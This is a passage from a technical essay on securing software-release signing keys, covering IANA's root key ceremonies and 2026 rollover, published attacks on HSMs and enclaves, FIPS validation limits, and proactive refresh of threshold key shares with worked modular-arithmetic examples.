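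This check runs on the ceremony computer, outside the HSM. If somebody replaced the program, three honest officers could activate the HSM for a malicious request. IANA reduces this risk by publishing the program's source code and the computer's entire operating system, along with the system's digest, so that outsiders can examine what runs. Witnesses also follow a script line by line and record every departure from it.

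IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) shows how long this takes. The ceremony in El Segundo on 12 August 2026 was scheduled for four hours. The names of the published log files indicate that the first signing run took place two hours after the scheduled start and that three more followed within 16 minutes. IANA also published footage from three cameras, the annotated script and a certificate of destruction for two old HSMs.

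### The key change of October 2026

That ceremony prepared a change of the root key itself. According to IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*, IANA generated the new key in April 2024 and published it in January 2025. IANA began signing with the new key on 11 October 2026. It plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027 and remove it in March.

The long overlap gives resolvers time to learn the new key. Those that update automatically must see it for 30 days before they trust it. In July 2026, ICANN said that more than 95 per cent of the resolvers that report their status had adopted it. On 15 October, ICANN said that the change had gone as planned and that it was assessing reports that some systems had been affected, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from JPRS, Japan's domain registry.

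IANA also prepared for failure. The August logs list one signing run to move to the new key, one to extend the existing phase and two to back out. If the change had gone badly, IANA would not have had to assemble three officers in a hurry. It can postpone or reverse every stage until it revokes the old key.

The change also shows that an HSM can tie its owner to a manufacturer. According to slides published by NOG.fi, IANA generated an earlier successor key in 2023 but abandoned it because the HSM model had reached the end of its life. ICANN says the move to new HSMs required a new key. A software company could replace its deployment key much faster because it would only have to update its executor.

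### What agents' approvals can borrow

IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles* lists a minimum of about 13 attendees. At four hours per person, each ceremony takes 52 hours, so a company that held one for each of 200 software releases a year would need about 10,400 hours. The policy also allows 30 days' notice for arranging a ceremony, which is too slow for an urgent security fix. Even with quarterly ceremonies, people may be unable to attend, and IANA's *KSK Emergency Rollover Plan* counts the absence of officers as a possible medium-level incident.

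A ceremony suits the few actions that all later approvals depend on. The software company could hold one to install the executor's first list of approvers, or to create a key that signs later versions of the list. Two approvers, an outside auditor and a written script would probably be enough. Routine releases would then need only the approvers' own devices.

Other parts of IANA's practice are cheap enough for everyday use:

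- Approvers can confirm a release's digest with the build team by phone, which takes a minute and doesn't depend on the approval page.
- They can approve the way back along with the release. If the release fails at night, the executor can restore the previous version without waking three people. The company must protect this unused approval and let it expire, or an intruder could use it to bring back an old flaw.
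- A powerful key can authorise a weaker one for a limited time. Santhanalakshmi Ganesan's design has a person sign a mandate that lists the services an agent may use, the actions it may take and an expiry date. The agent's own key then handles routine work within those limits.
- IANA requires recovery holders to prove every year that they still have their shares. An annual test signature from each approver would reveal lost keys before an emergency does.

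### Flaws in the devices themselves

HSMs and security keys are small computers, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract keys from them. The conditions for each attack matter as much as its effect:

| Published | Effect | What the attacker needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Researchers extracted protected keys from 9 of 17 security tokens by combining permitted PKCS#11 commands | A logged-in session with the token |
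| 2017 | A weakness called ROCA made it possible to compute some RSA private keys | The public key and a lot of computing time, but no access to the device |
| 2019 | Researchers from the wallet company Ledger took control of one manufacturer's HSM, read its secrets and installed altered firmware | The ability to send the HSM commands, but no login |
| 2024 | The security firm NinjaLab recovered a signing key from a YubiKey 5, a widely used security key | The device itself, laboratory equipment costing about €11,000 and expert knowledge |

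In the 2010 result, an attacker who could only use the device obtained the key, which blurs the distinction between misuse and theft. The 2019 flaws were more serious for a data centre because an intruder on a server that communicates with the HSM may already meet the condition for exploiting them. The manufacturer released corrected firmware.

The 2024 finding concerned a side channel, meaning that the device leaked information through a physical effect, here its electromagnetic emissions while signing. The fault was in a cryptographic library from the chip maker Infineon. Yubico, which makes the YubiKey, replaced the library in new products, but owners can't update the firmware on existing keys. Yubico rated the problem as moderate. For most approvers, malware on the laptop is still much more likely than an attack by a thief with laboratory equipment.

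A copied key could still approve releases without the owner's fingerprint or PIN, since the copy doesn't have to require either. A counter that rises with each signature is a partial defence. Suppose the genuine key last signed with the number 41. The thief's copy signs with 42, and the executor accepts it. When the owner next signs, also with 42, the executor detects that the number hasn't risen and raises an alarm. By then the thief has made one approval, which isn't enough on its own to release anything under a 3-of-5 rule.

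### When every signer has the same model

A design flaw in a device affects everyone who uses it, but it isn't always a common-cause compromise. An attacker using the 2024 technique against five identical security keys would still have to steal and open three of them. With a flaw like ROCA, the attacker might need only the executor's list of public keys, and could work on all five without time pressure.

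The company can limit the damage by ensuring that no more than two of its five approvers use the same model of security key. It should also check what is inside the keys, because different brands can contain the same chip. ROCA and the 2024 flaw both came from Infineon code that several manufacturers used.

Using different HSM models makes theft harder only if each model holds a different key. IANA's policy covers HSMs from two product lines, Keyper and Thales Luna. If both hold a copy of the same key, an attacker can steal it from whichever is easier to break. The second model still protects against running out of working devices.

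### Enclaves and remote attestation

An enclave is an isolated region of an ordinary processor. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory and prevents other programs, including the operating system, from reading it. Intel's SGX isolates part of a program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP isolate a whole virtual machine. Companies can rent enclaves by the hour. Enclaves can run almost any program, so detailed approval rules are easier to put in an enclave than in most HSMs.

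Remote attestation lets someone elsewhere check which program is in the enclave before trusting it with a key:

1. The processor computes a digest of the program as it loads. This is called a measurement.
2. It signs the measurement, together with a fresh random number from the person checking, using a key that the chip maker vouches for.
3. The checker verifies the signature and compares the measurement with the expected one.
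4. If they match, the checker sends the key over a channel that ends inside the enclave.

Santhanalakshmi Ganesan uses this for cloud agents. An attacker who has altered the agent's software image gets no keys, because the measurement no longer matches. The design also ranks key storage from lowest to highest: ordinary software, dedicated security chips, and enclaves. A service could require at least a security chip and human approval before an agent publishes a package.

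Attestation identifies the program but doesn't show that it is safe. A signing program that accepts every well-formed request still produces a valid attestation.

Three physical attacks published in autumn 2025 also weakened the evidence that attestation provides. Battering RAM broke protections in SGX and SEV-SNP with a device costing about $50, placed between the processor and its memory. WireTap extracted an attestation key from an SGX server with less than $1,000 of equipment. TEE.fail extended this kind of attack to servers with newer DDR5 memory, including those that use TDX. All three required physical access to the server. Intel and AMD replied that these products are not designed to resist such attacks.

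That reply is reasonable for a company that trusts its cloud provider's buildings and staff, but less reassuring where the enclave is supposed to make such trust unnecessary. Suppose five organisations each run a signer on their own premises and rely on attestation to know that the others follow the rules. Each operator can physically open their own server, and one who extracts an attestation key can run a different program, present a valid-looking attestation and receive a key share in readable form.

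The problem could be worse if the system hands a share to anyone with a valid attestation, because the same operator could then pretend to be three enclaves and collect three shares. The company should give shares only to machines it has registered, and should know who can physically reach them. Santhanalakshmi Ganesan excludes physical attacks on secure hardware from the threat model. The order of the top two grades may be wrong for an attacker with physical access to the server, because a dedicated tamper-resistant chip may protect a key better than an enclave.

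### What FIPS 140-3 validation certifies

Manufacturers often advertise HSMs as validated to FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for cryptographic modules. NIST runs the validation programme jointly with Canada's cyber security agency. An accredited laboratory tests a particular version of the hardware and firmware. It checks, among other things, that the approved algorithms give correct results, that the device authenticates its operators as claimed, and that it can erase its keys.

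The standard has four levels. Level 1 has few physical requirements, Level 2 requires tampering to leave visible evidence, and Level 3 adds stronger resistance and a response to tampering. Level 4 also covers attacks that use abnormal temperatures or voltages. IANA's policy accepts HSMs that meet Level 4 of the previous standard, FIPS 140-2, and HSMs that meet Level 3 of FIPS 140-3 or are still under review for it.

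An HSM's validation certificate doesn't cover the program that sends requests, the people who hold the cards or whether the signing policy is sound. An HSM could therefore sign a thief's transfers while working exactly as validated.

Validation doesn't rule out undiscovered flaws either. The products affected by the 2024 finding included FIPS-validated YubiKeys. NinjaLab noted that the flaw in Infineon's library went undetected for 14 years, through about 80 evaluations under Common Criteria, another certification scheme. A certificate covers only particular versions, so an urgent firmware fix may leave a device unvalidated until the new version has been tested. A company that must use validated devices should decide beforehand whether it would run the flawed version or the unvalidated one in the meantime.

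### Checking the action inside the device

The best defence against misuse is an HSM that checks what it is signing. Porechna describes an arrangement that custody firms already use for digital assets. A rule engine, typically inside an HSM, checks each approver's signature on the intended transaction. Once it has enough valid signatures, it creates the transaction itself and signs it with a master key. The calling server can't substitute another transaction after the check, because it never supplies the final bytes.

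For the company's releases, the HSM could work as follows:

1. It receives the full description of the release and the approvers' signatures, and refuses a request that contains only a digest.
2. It decodes the description and rejects any field or type of action that it doesn't recognise.
3. It computes the digest itself and verifies three signatures against its own list of approvers.
4. It applies fixed limits, for example that no release may alter the executor or add an administrator.
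5. It checks that the approvals haven't expired and that nobody has used them before.
6. It writes the deployment order from the decoded fields and signs that.

An intruder on the calling server can then obtain a signature only for a release that three approvers signed and that falls within the limits. The device can also require a signed statement from a separate build machine that the release was built from the reviewed source code.

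The fifth step needs reliable memory and a reliable clock. Many companies run two HSMs with the same key in case one fails. If each keeps its own list of used approvals, an intruder can use every approval twice, once on each device. The two must share one list, or the company must let only one sign at a time.

The main weakness, as Porechna points out, is that an intruder who takes over the rule engine and its master key needs no approvals. The rules also add code that can contain errors, and whoever can replace the rules controls every signature. The HSM should therefore accept new rules only if the approvers have signed them, under the stricter threshold the company uses for other policy changes.

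A company can avoid the master key if its executor can check the approvers' signatures directly. Those checks can still run inside an HSM, where they are harder to alter, but the HSM then holds no secret that could authorise a release. The master key is worth its risk mainly when the final system is an older one that accepts only one signature.

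## How much does refreshing key shares help?

Good hardware makes a key share harder to copy, but an intruder may have years to try. If the software company never changes the five shares of its deployment key, a thief who copies one share in March and another in October needs only one more. Share refresh replaces all five shares at regular intervals without changing the key, so the thief has to copy three within a single interval.

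### An intruder who moves between signers

The usual definition of an unforgeable scheme lets an attacker choose at most m − 1 signers and corrupt only those. Ostrovsky and Yung (1991), in *How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks*, introduced an attacker who moves from machine to machine like a virus or worm. This mobile adversary controls only a limited fraction of the machines at any one time, but may eventually have controlled all of them.

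If the shares in a 3-of-5 scheme never change, an attacker who breaks into a different signer each month has the key after three months, even if only one signer is compromised at a time. *Proactive Secret Sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, 1995) addresses this by dividing time into periods and giving the holders new shares at the start of each one. For a key that has to last five years, weekly refresh cuts the time an attacker has to collect enough shares from five years to one week.

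### How the holders make new shares

In Shamir's method, the key is the value of a random curve at x = 0. If the holders add another curve that is zero at that point, every share changes but the key does not. For a 3-of-5 key, they proceed as follows:

1. Each holder draws a random parabola of the form ax + bx², which is zero at x = 0.
2. Each holder publishes commitments to a and b, and sends every other holder one encrypted point on the parabola. The message carries a signature and the number of the period.
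3. Each holder checks the points received against the senders' commitments.
4. If a point fails the check, its recipient accuses the sender. The sender can answer by revealing the point and showing that it matches the encrypted message everyone has already seen. The holders then ignore the contribution of whoever was at fault and alert the administrators.
5. Each holder adds the remaining points, including one from their own parabola, to the old share.
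6. Each holder erases the old share and everything used to compute the new one.

In the 2-of-3 example modulo 17, the key is 5, the line is 5 + 3x and the shares are 8, 11 and 14. Suppose the three holders draw the lines x, 6x and 14x. These add up to 21x, which is 4x modulo 17. Adding 4x to the old line gives 5 + 7x, so the new shares are 12, 2 and 9. The first two still give the key, since 2·12 − 2 = 22, which is 5 modulo 17. A thief who combines the first holder's old share with the second holder's new one gets 2·8 − 2 = 14 instead of 5.

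The thief cannot correct the error. The old share shows only that the key plus the old slope is 8, and the new share shows only that the key plus twice the new slope is 2. Since the holders chose the change in slope at random, all 17 possible keys fit both facts equally well.

The check in the third step can again use powers of 8 modulo 103. The holder who drew 6x publishes 8⁶ = 9. The third holder receives 6·3 = 18, which is 1 modulo 17, and confirms that 8¹ and 9³ are both 8. If the sender had cheated by drawing 2 + 6x, the third holder would have received 3, and the check would have failed because 8³ is 100, not 8. Without the check, the key would have changed from 5 to 7, and the executor would have rejected every later signature. Such checks are easy to get wrong. Nikov, Nikova and Preneel found attacks on existing refresh schemes that included them, and proposed repairs.

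### How often to refresh

Suppose, for illustration, that a thief has a 1 per cent chance each month of stealing any given share, independently of the others. Without refresh, the thief has about a 7 per cent chance of getting at least three of the five shares within 24 months. With monthly refresh, the thief must steal at least three in the same month, and the chance over the same 24 months falls to about 0.024 per cent.

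| How often the holders refresh | Chance that a thief gets the key within 24 months |
|---|---|
| Never | 7.0% |
| Every year | 2.4% |
| Every quarter | 0.20% |
| Every month | 0.024% |
| Every week | 0.0013% |

These results assume that each refresh also removes the intruder from any machine they have taken over. An intruder who is still there can read the new share. The protection depends on whichever the company does less often, refreshing shares or cleaning its signers. If it refreshes monthly but cleans quarterly, the intruder can keep taking over machines for three months, and the risk is 0.20 per cent. The risk is the same if it cleans monthly and refreshes quarterly, because a stolen share then works for up to three months.

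Refresh also gives little protection against a common-cause compromise. If the chance of a single intrusion reaching every signer is 1 per cent a year, the total risk over 24 months is about 8.8 per cent without refresh, 2.2 per cent with quarterly refresh and 2.0 per cent with monthly refresh. In that case, the company would gain far more from separating its signers than from refreshing every week.

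In *Proactive Refresh for Accountable Threshold Signatures*, Boneh, Partap and Rotem suggest that refreshing key shares could have made the Ronin and Multichain thefts harder. This seems doubtful, because in both systems a single compromise could give an attacker control of enough signers at once to meet the threshold, and anyone with access to Multichain's cloud account could also have read the new shares.

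### Erasing the old shares

After a refresh, an old share can't be combined with new ones to recover the key, but m old shares from the same period are still enough to recover it. *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (2026), which describes refresh for a post-quantum signature scheme, states that old shares become useless afterwards. This is true only if nobody can collect m of them from one period, so holders must erase their old shares.

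If every holder keeps all the old shares, refreshing achieves nothing. A thief who breaks into one server in June, another in September and another the following spring will find a January share on each, so the risk over 24 months is back at 7 per cent.

A company can keep old shares unintentionally if its backup system stores nightly copies of the signing servers for 90 days. Snapshots that engineers keep to replay an agent's runs pose the same risk if the agent's server holds a share. Deleting a file may not be enough, because a solid-state drive can retain data that a program has overwritten. One solution is to encrypt each period's share with a fresh key that never leaves the server's HSM. Destroying that key at the end of the period makes every copy of the share unreadable.

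Nobody can verify that a dishonest holder has erased a share. Suppose three people held shares in January, each secretly kept a copy, and all three have since left the company. They can still rebuild the key, no matter how many times their successors have refreshed the shares. Refreshing after each departure stops former employees who took only the share they had when they left, but not three who kept shares from the same period. To prevent that, the company needs hardware that does not release shares, or a new key.

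### Cleaning the signers

Ostrovsky and Yung assume that defenders can find infected machines as fast as the attacker infects new ones, and consider this reasonable in practice. Herzberg and colleagues assume that administrators reboot a server as soon as anyone detects an attack or a departure from the protocol. But an intruder who only copies a share does not depart from the protocol, so the other holders have nothing to detect. The attackers at Binance could still use an infected computer weeks later.

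The company should therefore rebuild its signing servers just before each refresh, whether or not anyone suspects an intrusion. If an intruder is on a server during the refresh, Herzberg and colleagues count that server as compromised in the periods both before and after it, because the intruder can see the old share and the numbers that change it. Rebuilding the server after the refresh removes the intruder but leaves them with a share that works until the next refresh.

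An administrator can rebuild a server without seeing its share, because rebuilding requires only the correct program and the other servers' public keys. But anyone who controls an account that can rebuild all five servers can also install malware on all five. Under a 3-of-5 rule, no administrator should be able to rebuild more than two servers, so the company needs three administrators to cover all five.

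Refresh is better suited to servers that hold shares than to people who approve releases on their own devices. A company can rebuild five servers overnight, but approvers are unlikely to agree to have their phones and laptops wiped every month.

### Protecting the messages between holders

An intruder who copies a server's private communication key can impersonate that server in later refreshes. In Herzberg and colleagues' scheme, every server chooses new communication keys at the start of each period and announces the public ones, signed with its old private key. If an intruder uses a stolen key to announce a false replacement, the real server's announcement contradicts it, which proves to everybody that somebody compromised the server. The administrators must then reboot it.

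This relies on the model's assumption that an intruder cannot block an honest server's messages. An intruder who controls part of the company's network might block the real announcement so that the other servers see only the false one. The administrators should therefore confirm new keys by another route.

Old decryption keys are also dangerous. Suppose an attacker records the encrypted messages from every refresh, and steals a share and a decryption key from three servers in three different months. If the servers never changed their decryption keys, the attacker can read enough of the recorded messages to convert the three shares to the same month and compute the signing key. Each server must therefore use a fresh decryption key for every refresh and erase it afterwards.

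### Holders who miss a refresh

Waiting until everyone is available would often delay the refresh. If each holder is unavailable 10 per cent of the time, all five are available only 59 per cent of the time. Under the protocol of Herzberg and colleagues, the others can refresh without the missing holder's contribution, but that holder's old share can no longer be combined with the new ones.

The others can restore the missing share without revealing their own. Suppose the third holder in the modulo-17 example was offline and still has the old share 14 instead of 9. The other two have 12 and 2. If they sent these shares, the third holder could compute the key, so they draw random lines that are zero at x = 3, such as 2(x − 3) and 3(x − 3), and exchange points on them. The lines add up to 5(x − 3), which is 7 at x = 1 and 12 at x = 2 modulo 17. The first holder sends 12 + 7 = 19, which is 2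 modulo 17, and the second sends 2 + 12 = 14. The third holder finds the line through these two points, which rises by 12 at each step. Its value at x = 3 is 26, which is 9 modulo 17, the correct share. At x = 0 the line gives 7, so it does not reveal the key.

The same procedure repairs shares that an attacker has altered or destroyed. Without repair, an attacker could make a 3-of-5 key unusable by damaging three shares over several years. To find damaged shares, all the holders publish values that depend on everyone's current shares but don't reveal those shares, and the majority decides which values are correct.

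The protocol requires that an attacker control fewer than half of the holders in any period, so that the honest holders can outvote the corrupt ones. A 3-of-5 rule meets this condition because it is designed to withstand two corrupt holders. A 5-of-7 rule should withstand four, which is more than half, so it fails the condition. *Communication-Efficient Proactive Secret Sharing for Dynamic Groups with Dishonest Majorities* (Eldefrawy, Lepoint and Leroux, 2019) proposes a protocol for groups with a corrupt majority.

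*Efficient Non-Interactive Key Refresh with Multiple Independent Refreshers for Threshold Cryptography* (Lambić, 2026) describes a design in which independent outside parties send refresh material to the signers, who do not have to coordinate with one another. Not every refresher has to take part each time. If at least one honest refresher takes part between two compromises, shares stolen in the first cannot be combined with shares stolen in the second. Lambić advises replacing the key when very few honest refreshers remain, but that may be hard to judge, since a corrupt refresher can behave correctly until an attack. An offline signer presumably also keeps the old share until they return and apply the new material, so a thief who takes their laptop before then can still find it.

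### Moving from one set of shares to the next

The sabotage of re-sharing that Aumasson and Shlomovits described leaves the holders with a mixture of old and new shares. *PIVOT*, a preprint by Sharma and Srivastava (2026), uses certificates to prevent this. Its servers jointly compute a secret function, not signatures, but the transition to new shares works the same way. The servers first agree on the commitments for the new shares and on a certificate for the new period. They then start using the new shares, and only afterwards erase the old ones. Every request names one certificate, and each server must prove that its share belongs to that certificate's period, so the servers can identify one that uses the wrong share and restart without it.

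### When the holders themselves change

If departing approvers hand their shares to their successors, a mobile adversary, who controls different holders over time, may be able to collect enough shares to compute the key. Hacking Distributed's *Decentralize Your Secrets with CHURP* (2019) describes a case in which any three of five shares are enough. An attacker controls two of the five holders, A1 and A2. Then A2 and A3 leave and pass their shares to B2 and B3. The attacker switches to controlling B2 and B3, and so never controls more than two holders at a time, but has now seen the shares of A1, A2 and A3 and can compute the key.

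The old holders can avoid this by creating completely new shares for the new group. In the design by Sharma and Srivastava, each member of an old quorum multiplies their share by its weight in the reconstruction and splits the result among the new holders. After the refresh in the modulo-17 example, the first two holders have shares 12 and 2, with weights 2 and −1. Their weighted shares are 24 and −2, which equal 7 and 15 modulo 17. If they split these with the lines 7 + 3x and 15 + 10x, the sum is 5 + 13x modulo 17. Three new holders receive 1, 14 and 10, and the key is still 5. The old holders can also change the threshold by using curves of a different degree. Each of them must prove that they split the correct number, because otherwise one of them could change the key.

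In *CHURP*, Maram, Zhang and colleagues (2019) consider an attacker who controls two of five holders in both the old group and the new one, and so may control four machines during the handover, when both groups are active. CHURP therefore raises the number of shares needed for the key from three to five during the handover and lowers it afterwards. It also sends about 2 megabytes for a group of 100 if everyone behaves correctly, compared with 5 gigabytes for the best earlier protocol, though a company with five signers would hardly notice that saving. The CHURP repository describes its code as an academic prototype not meant for deployment.

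In *Long Live The Honey Badger*, Yurek, Xiang and colleagues criticise existing protocols for changing groups because they handle faults poorly. Faults during a handover can do lasting damage. Trail of Bits warned that the missing check it found in key generation could let one participant make a key permanently unrecoverable in most re-sharing schemes of a common type.

### Attacks that refresh cannot stop

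Refreshing the shares doesn't stop someone who has already rebuilt the key, because refreshing is designed to keep the key the same. It also doesn't stop any three current holders from signing whatever they like together. If one of them is about to leave, they may gain something by acting before the next refresh, but otherwise they can take as long as they want.

An intruder in a live signing service doesn't need any shares. A refresh an hour before the Binance theft would have given the signers new shares, but they would probably still have signed the same transfers. The remedies for this kind of intrusion are the checks, limits and revocation procedures around the service.

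Refreshing key shares may add risk if the threshold software has a flaw that lets one participant extract the key, because each refresh gives a malicious participant another exchange of messages to exploit. A company should fix such a flaw before it refreshes the shares.

### Refreshing shares or replacing keys

Key rotation creates a new key with a new public key and makes the executor reject the old one. It stops a thief who already has the whole key, which refresh cannot do. But on a blockchain it usually means moving the assets to a new address, which is why wallet companies offer refresh as a product feature. Silence Laboratories' *Key refresh*, documentation for a wallet whose shares are on a phone and a server, emphasises that the address, balance and transaction history stay the same after a refresh.

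The software company has less reason to avoid rotation. The holders can generate a new deployment key, and the administrators can install its public key on the executor under the stricter approval rule for policy changes. Rotation takes more work if many older systems also check the key, or if one of them has the public key built in.

Signers with separate keys have no shares to refresh. As Boneh and colleagues point out, a thief who copies one of these keys can sign for its owner for as long as the public key remains valid. Custody firms therefore replace all the keys and register the new public keys, which is burdensome enough to limit how often they do it.

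Boneh and colleagues combine refresh with signatures that name their signers. In one of their constructions, all the signers hold shares of a permanent key and refresh them every period. They use this key to certify a new set of signing keys for the period, and those keys sign the actions. The verifier needs only the permanent public key. All five signers have to take part in each certification, even if three are enough to approve a release. A thief who gets three signing keys from the same period can use them forever, because the verifier cannot check when a signature was made. The most practical constructions in the paper also guarantee protection from false blame only to signers whose keys the attacker never obtained in any period.

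The company can get a better result by changing the keys on the executor's list. If all five approvers replaced their keys every month, a thief would have the same 0.024 per cent chance of getting three valid keys within 24 months, and those keys would stop working at the end of the month. But if the keys are in hardware that does not release them, monthly replacement adds little, and each change to the list gives an attacker another chance to enrol a false key. It is usually enough to replace a key when its owner leaves, loses the device or suspects an intrusion. Safe's *FROST Brings Secure, Scalable Threshold Signatures to the EVM* likewise says that threshold signatures complement owner management in Safe accounts but do not replace it.

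| Situation | Response |
|---|---|
| Servers hold shares of a long-lived key and nobody suspects a theft | Rebuild the servers and refresh on a schedule |
| A thief has certainly taken no more than m − 1 shares from any one period | Rebuild the affected servers and refresh immediately |
| A thief may have m shares from one period, or the whole key | Rotate the key |
| A flaw in the threshold software may have exposed the key | Repair the software, then rotate the key |
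| A signer with a separate key leaves or loses a device | Replace that signer's key on the executor's list |
| An intruder can submit requests to the signing service | Cut off the service and remove the intruder, then rotate the key if they may have copied it |

After a break-in, a company often will not know how many shares the thief has, especially if the thief erased the logs. Rotating the key when a refresh would have been enough wastes perhaps a day of work, but refreshing when the company should have rotated leaves the thief with a working key. A company that controls its own executor should therefore rotate when in doubt.
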